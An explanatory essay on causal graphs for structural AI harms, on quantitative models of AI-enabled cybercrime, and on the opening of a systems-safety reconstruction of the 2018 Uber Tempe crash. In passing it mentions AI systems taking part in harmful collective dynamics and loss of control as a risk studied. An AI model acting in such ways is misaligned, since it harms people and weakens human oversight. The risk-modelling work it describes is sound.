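# Representing AI harms that have no proximate cause

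## Causal graphs and the ways a harm can lack a proximate cause

Accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm usually involve a system that behaves in a way its makers did not intend, or a person who uses it to hurt others. Some harms fit neither description. They may build up from many small interactions, or come from competition between firms or states, or from wide reliance on the same systems, even though no single part fails and no single actor could have prevented them by holding back. Writers on AI policy call this structural risk, meaning risk that arises from the incentives and environment that AI creates or enters, and not mainly from one actor's malice or mistake.

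Risk analysts often use causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, and they tend to draw them from a mechanism to a harm. How well such a graph can represent a harm with no obvious culprit depends on what a causal graph is and what people mean by "no proximate cause."

### Graphs and interventions

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows. An arrow from smoking to lung cancer means that a change in smoking can change whether cancer occurs. Equations state how each variable depends on the variables that point to it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Joseph Halpern (2014) gives the example of a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes, MD be 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and FF be 1 if the forest burns. If either is enough to start a fire, then FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, then FF = min(L, MD). The arrows are the same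 in both cases, so the graph alone does not show whether stopping the arsonist would save the forest.

To find that out, one carries out an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value, removing the equation that determined it, and leaving every other equation unchanged. Suppose lightning has struck and the arsonist has dropped the match. Setting MD to 0 prevents the fire in the wet forest but not in the dry one.

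Interventions distinguish causes from correlations. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) define their field as the study of the consequences of interventions. The legal scholar Gerhard Wagner (2024) gives the standard example in *Causal AI*. Ice cream sales and crime rise together because warm weather raises both. A causal graph of this has an arrow from temperature to each and none between them, and an intervention that stopped all ice cream sales would not change crime.

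Most causal graphs in use are directed acyclic graphs, in which no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Halpern keeps to this type because, once the background conditions are fixed, one can solve the equations in order and get exactly one answer. Bayesian networks, which attach a table of probabilities to each variable, are also directed acyclic graphs.

Wagner stresses that the modeller has to combine data with existing science and some guesswork to build a causal graph, and that a variable left out of the graph can distort everything inside it. Halpern divides variables into those the model explains and those it takes as given, and under his definition only the first kind can be causes. Oxygen is the standard illustration. Everyone takes it for granted in an ordinary forest fire, and a model without a variable for oxygen cannot identify oxygen as a cause, though it might well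 be one on Mount Everest. Similarly, a modeller who treats an economic condition such as competition between firms as background has ruled it out as a cause before doing any calculation.

### The but-for test and proximate cause

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that Anglo-American courts treat causation as two separate requirements. One is cause in fact, and the dominant test for it, the but-for test, is whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's act. This is in effect an intervention, because the court sets one variable, the act, to "did not happen" and works out what would have followed.

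Asking what would have happened without the defendant's wrongful act is also vaguer than it looks. If a defendant wrongly destroyed a life preserver and a sailor then drowned, the court has to decide whether to imagine a preserver within reach or one that the heavy seas would have destroyed anyway. A causal graph removes some of this vagueness, because the modeller must say which value the variable takes instead.

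Proximate cause is the other requirement, and it limits which factual causes bring liability. Suppose a man stabs a woman, who refuses medical treatment on religious grounds and dies. She would have lived but for the stabbing, yet a court must still decide whether he is legally responsible for her death. The law needs some such limit because the but-for test counts far too many things as causes. The encyclopedia notes that oxygen over England and the obesity of Henry VIII were probably both necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. But the limit has no crisp definition. Courts say that a proximate cause must be direct, or foreseeable, or not too remote, and their decisions show that these tests differ. Wagner treats proximate cause as a normative question about how much of the harm lies within the risk that the defendant created.

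Writers on AI risk use "proximate cause" more loosely, for the last event in the chain before the harm. A harm may therefore lack a proximate cause because no single act passes the but-for test, or because whatever passes it is too remote or impersonal for anyone to be held responsible for it.

### Structure as a way of looking at risk

The case for looking beyond the last step before a harm goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, analysts sorted AI risks into misuse, where people use a system unethically or maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both views tend to focus on that last step. Policy then focuses there too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits, although the causal chain is often much longer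 and offers more places to intervene.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system of 1914 as their illustration. Interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. The railways ran as designed, and nobody misused them. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe note, historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example shows little more than that harm can arise this way.

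The structural view assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if any one agent behaved differently. The accident and misuse views instead picture one agent, a malicious user or an incautious engineer, whose different behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the structural case to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. In a causal graph, this means that the but-for test fails for every agent while some variable further back passes it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume this without showing it, and it cannot hold everywhere. Whether it holds in a given case depends on the causal model's equations.

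In their account, AI and its surroundings influence each other. Better data processing might let one state track another's hidden missiles, which would give even a defensively minded government a reason to strike early in a crisis. The war that followed need not involve any AI system. Existing pressures also shape how people build and use AI, as when engineers at Uber switched off a test car's emergency brake before a fatal crash in 2018.

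In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone (2022) advise against treating structural risk as a third class beside accidents and misuse. They see structure primarily as a perspective that can be taken on any risk, including accidents and misuse, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can ask how much structural causes matter for a particular risk, or how far a change in incentives would reduce it. They still find two groupings useful. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as a developer trading safety for performance under competitive pressure. The second is "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI, such as the nuclear case. Both overlap with accidents and misuse. Clarke wrote more simply in a later comment that things go wrong through malintent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture of all three.

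Others still use "structural risk" to name a class of risks. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, holds that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". Clarke and Whittlestone think this kind of claim about shares has no clear meaning. Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also treats structural risks as a class, consisting of harms that a change in one person's behaviour or in one system would not have prevented. In effect, these harms fail the but-for test. The plan adds that nobody intends them and that their causes extend over a long enough time for society, in principle, to counteract them. It then leaves them out of scope, on the ground that a single technical solution is unlikely. Treating structural risks as a class makes this exclusion easier,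 since a research programme could not so easily set aside a perspective that applies to all risks.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, builds on Clarke's two groupings and adds another, which gives three categories:

- Antecedent structural causes, where something in society comes before the AI hazard. Kilian's examples include the norm among developers of releasing their work openly, which can spread unsafe models.
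- Antecedent AI system causes, where the technology comes first and society changes in response, as with social media algorithms that select what people see.
- Deleterious feedback loops, where the effects return to strengthen their own causes, as in a race between companies or states.

Kilian concedes that the sorting is something of a chicken-and-egg problem, because each interaction sets off others. This is a real difficulty, since two of the categories depend on what came first and a feedback loop has no clear beginning. The evidence behind the examples is also uneven. Kilian appeals largely to what is "widely believed" for the part that social media played in the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election. The categories are more useful for remembering where to look for causes than for deciding what form a graph should take.

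### Four situations that are easily confused

For that purpose it is better to sort cases by the pattern of their causes.

A harm can lack a proximate cause because it grows with the total of **many small contributions**. Clarke and Whittlestone mention the effect of fossil fuels on the climate, which requires neither misuse nor malfunction. DeepMind's plan lists possible examples from AI, including artificial companions that draw people away from more genuine relationships. Each contribution passes the but-for test for its own small share, since the harm would be slightly less without it, but no single contribution explains the whole. The causal graph is easy to draw, with many arrows running into a sum, but harder to estimate because each effect may be too small to measure.

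A harm is **overdetermined** when it has more than enough causes, so that taking one away changes nothing. For example, two fires join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire is a cause under a plain but-for test, but the law uniformly rejects that conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The best known of the other tests that legal theorists have proposed, the NESS test, counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm, so each fire qualifies through its own set. Halpern and Judea Pearl reach a similar result with interventions. If lightning and an arsonist's match could each have started a forest fire alone, the lightning counts as a cause because the fire would depend on it if the arsonist had kept the match. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025)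 describes the Halpern-Pearl account as perhaps the most prominent definition of actual causation.

In a variant called preemption, one fire burns everything before the other arrives, and the law treats the first fire as the cause. A developer who says that a rival would have released the same system a month later is describing preemption.

**Feedback loops.** In Kilian's account of the AI race, companies rush their systems to market to stay ahead, governments invest more for national security, and the investment pushes the companies to go even faster. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns of something similar among AI systems, which may adapt to one another and become unpredictable. Checking each system separately may not reveal this, because individually aligned agents can still take part in harmful collective dynamics, as *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) points out.

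A directed acyclic graph cannot contain a loop. Halpern's framework permits variables that depend on each other, but he sets these cases aside and suggests that choosing different variables will often remove the loop. A common choice is to index the variables by time, so that one company's haste this year affects its rival's haste next year, though the modeler must then supply equations for every time step.

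**Shared dependence on one system.** DeepMind's plan gives the example of everyone relying on the same AI assistant for morally important decisions, which could lock in a society's values. The assistant is a single variable upstream of everything else, so an intervention on it would reach all its users at once. But the case lacks a proximate cause in another sense, because the harm lies in the sameness of the advice across users. The assistant need not malfunction, and its advice to any one person may be unobjectionable.

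Shared dependence also makes errors coincide more often. Suppose ten offices use ten unrelated tools, each wrong on one day in ten. All ten offices will be wrong on the same day about once in ten billion days. If they share one tool with the same error rate, they will all be wrong together on one day in ten, although each office is wrong no more often.

### Ten firms and a threshold

A small example shows how the but-for test can fail for every actor while the causal graph remains perfectly ordinary. Ten firms each decide whether to adopt an AI tool, and a harm follows if six or more of them do. All ten face the same incentive, say the money that the tool saves, but some are more reluctant than others. Firm 1 adopts if the incentive is at least 1, firm 2 if it is at least 2, and so on up to firm 10. Write I for the incentive, Aᵢ for the decision of firm i (1 if it adopts, 0 if not) and H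 for the harm:

Aᵢ = 1 if I ≥ i, and 0 otherwise

H = 1 if A₁ + A₂ + … + A₁₀ ≥ 6, and 0 otherwise

The graph has twelve variables, with arrows from the incentive to each decision and from each decision to the harm. It contains no loop. The incentive now stands at 10, so every firm adopts and the harm occurs. Interventions then give these results:

| Intervention | Firms that adopt | Harm |
|---|---|---|
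| None | 10 | Yes |
| One firm abstains | 9 | Yes |
| Four firms abstain | 6 | Yes |
| Incentive cut from 10 to 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Incentive cut from 10 to 5 | 5 | No |

No single firm or group of four firms passes the but-for test, but the incentive does if it is cut enough. Cutting it from 10 to 6 persuades four firms to abstain but leaves the harm unchanged, so an observer who saw only that trial might conclude that incentives have no effect on it.

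The example also shows when Zwetsloot and Dafoe's assumption holds. If exactly six firms adopt, any one of them could have prevented the harm, but if ten do, a change by one firm makes no difference. Halpern describes a measure of such differences called the degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the actor. When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. In a model that contains only the ten decisions and the harm, four other firms must drop out first, so each firm has a degree of 1/5, compared with 1 when there are six adopters.

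The law can identify a cause even when the but-for test fails. It imposes liability where any two of three or more factors would have been enough to cause the harm and none was individually necessary. The UK Supreme Court went further in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021). Businesses had insured against losses from disease near their premises, and insurers argued that cases of Covid-19 elsewhere would have led to the same national restrictions anyway. The court treated each case of illness as a separate and equally effective cause of the restrictions, and held that an event can be a proximate cause even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient by itself. However, the ruling depended on the meaning of the insurance policies. Liability for wrongs generally requires a culpable defendant, and a firm that adopts a lawful tool may not be culpable.

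A regulator can use the graph to decide what to do because it includes the incentive, whereas naming all ten firms as causes would not be enough. A harm without a proximate cause can have a complete causal graph, and the graph can show a remedy that a search for the responsible firm would miss. For this to work, the modeller must include the incentive, since a graph of only the firms and the harm would leave out the most useful intervention. Someone must also be able to carry out that intervention. If the incentive comes from competition among the same ten firms, nobody may be able to set it to 5, and if each new adopter adds to the pressure on the rest, the graph has a loop.

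Real cases are harder to analyse than this one, and three questions help to distinguish them. Can a modeller draw the harm as a causal graph? Can anyone estimate the quantities in the graph, such as the threshold of six or each firm's reluctance? Does the graph show which change would reduce the harm? A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next. Kilian's diagram of the race between states has a plus or minus sign on each arrow, which shows whether one factor increases or decreases another but not by how much. In the ten-firm case, a regulator who knew only that the threshold was between four and eight would still know to reduce the incentive, but would have to cut it to 3 to be sure of preventing the harm.

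## Quantitative models of AI-enabled cybercrime

In the case of the ten firms, the numbers were given. Analysts who model a real harm have to find them, and among the harms that people attribute to AI, they have made the most progress with cybercrime. Cybercrime is well suited to modelling because criminals intend the harm, victims can put a dollar figure on it, and police forces and security firms have recorded attacks for years. Modellers therefore have a culprit, a sequence of steps and a countable loss, and their methods depend on all three.

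### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Most of the modeling tools come from nuclear power and aerospace. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as damage to a reactor core, and works backwards through the failures that could produce it. It joins them with AND gates, where all the failures must occur, and OR gates, where one is enough. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a power failure, and works forwards, branching at each safety system according to whether that system works. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts.

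An analyst can use a fault tree to find the minimal cut sets, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines as the smallest combinations of failures that cause the unwanted event. Every failure in such a set is necessary for the set to be sufficient, as the NESS test requires of a cause. So a fault tree can represent an overdetermined harm. In the ten-firm case, where any six adopters cause the harm, the tree has 210 minimal cut sets, one for each way of choosing six firms from ten.

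The incentive shared by all ten firms is harder to represent in a tree. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that trees are less suited to shared causes and feedback. Suppose each firm has a 1 in 10 chance of adopting the tool. An analyst who treats the decisions as independent will calculate about a 1 in 6,800 chance that six or more firms adopt it. If a single incentive leads all ten to adopt or decline together, that chance is 1 in 10.

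A Bayesian network solves this problem by making the incentive a common parent of the ten decisions, with an arrow to each. Each variable has a table that lists the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Given new evidence about one variable, software recalculates the probabilities of the others. The drawback is the size of the tables, since a harm with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 rows unless the modeller can replace them with a rule such as "six or more".

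### Six steps from a scenario to a dollar figure

Touzet and colleagues divide risk modelling into building scenarios, which trace how a source of danger leads to harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. They find that most work on AI does only one of the two. For instance, developers measure their systems' capabilities, which are sources of risk rather than harms. Murray and colleagues, most of whom also worked on that paper at SaferAI, try to combine both parts in a six-step method.

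They begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, target and attack. Their cybercrime lists allow 560 combinations. They discard implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded defence network, and prefer attacks that have been common in the past or that AI seems likely to help. They concede that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, but think this bias is acceptable for a forecast of about a year.

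Next they build a model of each scenario from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts that each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Imagine 50 criminal groups that each make four attempts a year. One attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected loss is:

50 × 4 × 0.05 × $2 million = $20 million a year

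The chance of success is usually the most complicated factor, so Murray and colleagues split it into steps. If an attack has three steps with chances of 50%, 40% and 25%, each given that the previous one worked, it succeeds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5% of the time. A defender who reduces any of these chances to zero stops the attack, so every step passes the but-for test.

That neat result is partly due to how Murray and colleagues built the model. To keep it small, they leave out any step that an attack could succeed without. A factor that makes attacks a little more likely but isn't necessary for them therefore has no step of its own, and experts can account for it only by adjusting their estimates for the other steps. This simplification is tolerable for cybercrime, but for a harm made up of many small contributions, it would leave out the contributions that the modeller wanted to study.

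The model uses an OR gate where attackers have a choice of routes. If two independent routes each have a 5% chance of success, the combined chance is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, and closing one route only lowers it to 5%. Modellers normally add a small "leak" term to such gates for routes they have not thought of, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity.

The third step is to estimate the baseline, the risk when attackers make no significant use of AI. The figures come from past incidents, published statistics and case studies, and a specialist reviews each model. To test the review, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. They had raised one step's chance of success from 50% to 85%, for example, and the reviewer proposed 60%. This suggests that the review can catch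 large errors, but the test involved only one specialist, who had been warned that some values might be false.

The fourth step is to gather evidence about uplift, the risk that AI adds to the baseline. Nobody can observe how much a particular AI system would raise each factor. Trials that compare people working with and without AI are expensive and soon out of date, and there are too few incident reports. Murray and colleagues therefore rely on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which developers test their systems. They choose benchmarks that the best systems cannot yet complete and whose tasks they can rank by difficulty.

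Experts then connect the benchmark to the four factors. For each of about five tasks, they estimate the value each factor would take if that task were the hardest an AI system could reliably do and attackers had full use of the system. Each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in the range. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group, and then answer again, without having to agree. One model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

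Suppose their answers for a certain AI system come to 60 groups, five attempts each and an 8% chance of success, with the damage unchanged. The expected loss becomes:

60 × 5 × 0.08 × $2 million = $48 million a year

The uplift is $28 million, which makes the loss 2.4 times as large. The number of attacks has risen by half, from 200 to 300, and the chance of success has risen by a factor of 1.6. The loss has more than doubled, although no single factor has, because the factors are multiplied together.

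In the last step, the modellers fit a probability curve to each expert's range and run a simulation. The computer draws a value for every factor from its curve, calculates the loss and repeats this many times, which gives a distribution of losses in place of a single figure. The shape of the curves matters a good deal. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a curve with lowest value a, peak m and highest value b, whose average is:

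(a + 4m + b) / 6

If the most likely damage per attack is $2 million but the possible range is $0.5 million to $9.5 million, the average is $3 million. The baseline loss in the example would then be $30 million a year instead of $20 million, even though the most likely damage per attack is still $2 million.

The distribution reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average loss, not how bad an unusually bad year could be. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate total damage when a few enormous attacks cause most of it, and recommend modelling those attacks separately.

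### Nine models of cyber misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the six steps to nine scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It uses the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 tasks in the style of security competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 tasks that involve real software flaws. The best results it used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The simulations date from October 2025, so the paper's "state of the art" refers to systems that are now more than a year old.

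The researchers approached 43 security experts for the estimates, and nine agreed to take part. These nine worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which alone required 50 sets of estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer in turn as five security specialists with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

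In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical system that could do every task in both benchmarks. The expected loss from phishing by amateurs rose the most, but otherwise there was no clear relation between the attackers' skill and the help they got from AI.

Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much each factor contributed to the increase. A Shapley value averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. Because the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its own increase. In the example with 60 groups, the number of groups accounts for 21% of the uplift, the number of attempts for 25% and the chance of success for 54%. No single factor dominated across the nine models, and the factor that mattered most in one scenario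 could be unimportant in another.

The two exceptions to the upward trend were espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the AI of 2025 seemed to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts reasoned that these tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same. In the damage example, cutting the highest value from $9.5 million to $3.5 million reduces the average from $3 million to $2 million. Some of the apparent benefit to victims therefore comes from the shape of the language model's uncertainty ranges.

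In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied through the model, so the human estimate of uplift could be more than ten times as large as the simulated one. The human estimates are not necessarily right, though. One human expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of it, and another gave the same answer for every task from the easiest to the hardest. The human estimates also varied more as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

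Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as which stage of an attack AI helps most, and for showing experts exactly where they disagree. The comparisons also warrant caution, because eight of the nine models rely on simulated experts. In an earlier test, the simulated experts agreed closely with only one of two groups of human experts, and in the one scenario here that humans also estimated, the human and simulated estimates were far apart. The models also leave out how defenders would respond and assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI they use. Both choices tend to raise the estimates.

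### Factors that move together

The multiplication in the example is safe only if the factors vary independently. Suppose experts are unsure whether there will be 40 groups or 80, and whether the chance of success will be 4% or 12%, with each value equally likely. The averages are still 60 groups and 8%. With five attempts per group and $2 million per success, the expected loss depends on which values occur together:

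| Relation between groups and success rate | Possible losses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $16, $32, $48 or $96 million, equally likely | $48 million |
| High with high, low with low | $16 or $96 million, equally likely | $56 million |
| High with low, low with high | $32 or $48 million, equally likely | $40 million |

If the two rise together, the expected loss is $8 million higher than under independence, and the chance of the worst outcome rises from 25% to 50%. If the number of attempts also varied with them, from three to seven, the expected loss would be $72 million.

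There are good reasons to expect such links. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, and that their models do not measure this effect. The workshop paper adds that AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a system that helps with one step of an attack is likely to help with others. A negative link is also possible if a wave of attacks makes companies more careful.

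The simulation captures part of the dependence. Each run takes all its values from one expert, so an expert who expects AI to matter greatly supplies high values throughout the run. The benchmark score is also a common parent of many factors. Touzet and colleagues also describe copulas, functions that link several distributions without changing any of them. Murray and colleagues considered using them but left them out for simplicity.

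A copula would correct the expected loss but would not show what a defender should do. Suppose better security cuts the chance of success from 8% to 5%. With 60 groups, the expected loss falls from $48 million to $30 million. If success attracts attackers, some groups will also give up, and with 50 left the expected loss falls to $25 million. But if better AI raises both the success rate and the number of attackers, better security may not drive any groups away. The two explanations can produce the same correlation, and only the arrows in a causal graph distinguish them.

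### Thresholds and bands

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues ask at what point the risk from an AI system becomes intolerable. AI developers have published their own thresholds, but these usually depend on a yes-or-no judgement about what a system can do, in terms such as "meaningful uplift" that each company can interpret for itself. Many also compare a new system with existing AI rather than with a world without AI, so risk can rise a little with each release and still look acceptable.

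Jackson and colleagues propose breaking each threshold into variables and connecting them in a Bayesian network. The variables would cover AI capabilities, attacker behaviour and the strength of defences, and a final variable would give the probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. They illustrate the approach with phishing. Analysts could vary the inputs to see which matters most, or start from an intolerable outcome and ask what probably led to it.

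Varying an input that has no causes within the network amounts to an intervention, but reasoning back from an outcome does not. This difference matters for prevention. If the network shows that intolerable risk usually goes with a large number of active attackers, the attackers may be a cause of the risk or only a sign that AI has become more capable, just as ice cream sales rise with crime without causing it. A Bayesian network can predict the effects of interventions only if every relevant arrow is causal, and having experts supply the probabilities does not establish that.

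Jackson and colleagues cite other industries as evidence that the method works with little data. In 2013, Khakzad and colleagues used Bayesian networks to model domino effects in industrial plants, where a small failure in one unit spreads to others. This is encouraging for harms that cascade through connected systems, but a standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent a later failure that feeds back into an earlier one.

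Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues present a different method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). As Jackson and colleagues describe it in the workshop paper, it starts from features of the AI system, including its capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. Assessors trace paths from these features to harms in society, and work backwards from the harms. They then place each harm in a severity band and a likelihood band, without estimating an exact probability. Touzet and colleagues report that the severity bands run from marginal to globally catastrophic.

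Bands suit the evidence better than precise figures, since experts may agree on an order of magnitude even if they cannot agree on anything narrower. But bands are less useful for choosing between two safety measures, because a measure that halves a risk may leave it in the same band.

Of the three methods, this one makes the most explicit room for harms with no proximate cause. Assessors have to consider how accumulation, correlation and the spread of a technology through society could enlarge a harm along its path. The suggested formula for likelihood is narrower:

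P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

The formula has no term for harms that do not require misuse. Assessors could replace "misuse" with "widespread use", but they would then need to know how the chance of harm changes with the number of users, which the formula does not help them estimate.

### Loops, snapshots and missing outcomes

The workshop paper is valuable because its authors build these models, and several also worked on the papers by Murray, Touzet and Wisakanto. It compares the scenario method with the network for risk thresholds and lists the remaining problems. One is that a standard Bayesian network has no loops, so it cannot directly represent feedback. Another is that most current models are static and cover one likely attack against one assumed set of defences, while real attackers and defenders respond to each other within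 an attack and from month to month.

Giving each variable a date, as in the case of the two rival companies, is a technical remedy for both problems. This year's successful attacks can then affect next year's number of attackers. In the example with 60 groups and 24 successful attacks a year, if every four successes attract one new group, there will be 66 groups in the second year. By the fifth year, the expected annual loss will have grown from $48 million to about $70 million, an increase that a model of the first year alone would miss.

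The result depends heavily on how many new groups each success attracts, and police and security firms have little data on this. If every two successes attracted a new group, the loss in the fifth year would be about $100 million. If success attracted no new groups, it would stay at $48 million. According to the workshop paper, it is technically feasible to include variables with dates or rules for how defenders respond, but they add substantially to the number of parameters and to the uncertainty.

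The number of pairs that might be correlated grows even faster, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. Ten variables tracked monthly for a year become 120 dated variables, which form 7,140 pairs. Using the same rules every month keeps this manageable, but it assumes that the way attackers and defenders behave does not change while AI is changing it. Most current models avoid the difficulty by assuming that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified". They also warn that modelling the dependencies can add so much new uncertainty that it defeats its own purpose.

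Another option is agent-based simulation, in which the modeller writes rules for individual attackers and defenders, and a computer simulates their interactions to show the overall result. Feedback arises from the agents' behaviour, so the modeller doesn't have to draw it as an arrow. But each rule contains assumptions, such as how quickly a company notices an attack or when a criminal group gives up. It can also be hard to tell which rule produced a result, whereas in a chain of necessary steps the effect of each step is clear. The modeller can still test an intervention by changing a rule and rerunning the simulation.

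The workshop participants largely agreed that the field will need several models instead of one. If models with different assumptions rank safety measures in the same order, a policymaker can use the ranking even when the dollar figures differ. The paper cites weather forecasting, where researchers average many models and give more weight to those with a better record. AI risk models have no comparable record, so the weights would be a matter of judgement. Agreement among models may also mean little if they rely on the same benchmarks or the same few experts, or share the same omissions. Each extra model also needs its own estimates, and the participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep even the present ones up to date.

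The models also leave out some of the risk, because no one can model every way in which AI might contribute to an attack. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods therefore produce lower bounds on risk. But the total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the chosen scenarios are not too high, and the assumptions about defences and safeguards in the nine cyber models could make them too high. Either way, the figures are poorly suited to showing that an AI system is safe, because a regulator enforcing a limit needs to know how high the risk could be.

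The biggest difficulty is validation. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes these models are meant to anticipate have not happened. Less extreme predictions can be partly tested. For example, one of Murray and colleagues' models predicts a substantial rise in a certain type of ransomware attack per criminal group once AI systems can do every BountyBench task. Security companies should be able to detect such a rise, but they would find it harder to identify the cause because AI systems, attackers and defences are all changing at once.

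Controlled trials can test single arrows in a network, for instance by measuring how much better novices perform a task with AI than without it. Researchers can also vary the inputs and see whether the conclusions change. In their paper on thresholds, Jackson and colleagues propose further checks, including whether a network covers all the important variables and whether it would have predicted new incidents from earlier data. A model could pass most of these tests and still have the wrong structure, because testing one arrow does not show whether others are missing.

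### Labour displacement and bias

The workshop paper covers only catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control. It excludes labour displacement and algorithmic bias, though it notes that some of its questions may apply to them too. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for "more diffuse risks that rely on cascading effects over time", such as labour market disruption. The risks they think it suits all involve an actor, an event that an analyst can divide into steps, and a measurable harm.

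The exclusion of bias looks mostly like a choice. Touzet and colleagues themselves apply one of the classical methods, an early review of possible hazards, to an imaginary AI system that allocates health care and welfare, and identify a path from biased training data to discriminatory decisions. The calculation would also resemble one for cybercrime, with the number of decisions replacing the number of attacks, the rate of wrongful refusals replacing the success rate, and a cost for each refusal. That cost and the level of bias before AI would be difficult to estimate, but ransomware models also depend on uncertain damages and a disputed baseline.

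Labour displacement fits these models less well. A company that replaces staff with software is not making an attempt that a safeguard might block, so there is no chain of necessary steps to interrupt. The harm from each dismissal also depends on how many other companies are doing the same. A worker may find another job within weeks if few others have lost theirs, but may not if a million have. In the four-factor formula, however, the modeller sets damage per event separately and multiplies it by the number of events.

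A causal graph could still include an arrow from the number of dismissals to the cost of each, and dated variables could track the effects on wages and on further automation. The obstacles are the formula, the one-year horizon and the lack of estimates for the new arrows. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also influences the choice of subject. It asks developers to model systemic risks and names four, the same four that Murray and colleagues designed their method to cover: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

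## The 2018 Uber crash and the systems safety approach

The cybercrime models divide a harm into steps and estimate the chance of each. Engineers who practise systems safety ask instead which controls should have kept a system out of danger, and why those controls were too weak. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, including its managers and regulators. Their method doesn't require an attacker or a broken part, so it may suit harms that have no proximate cause.

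The method is easiest to learn on an accident that investigators have documented in detail, such as the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The person whose job was to watch the road had a television show playing on her phone, so she at first seems to be the obvious culprit.

### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a main road outside a crosswalk. She died at the scene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, about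 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path into the car's lane |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary after each change, otherwise moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
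| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | Began a one-second pause on emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

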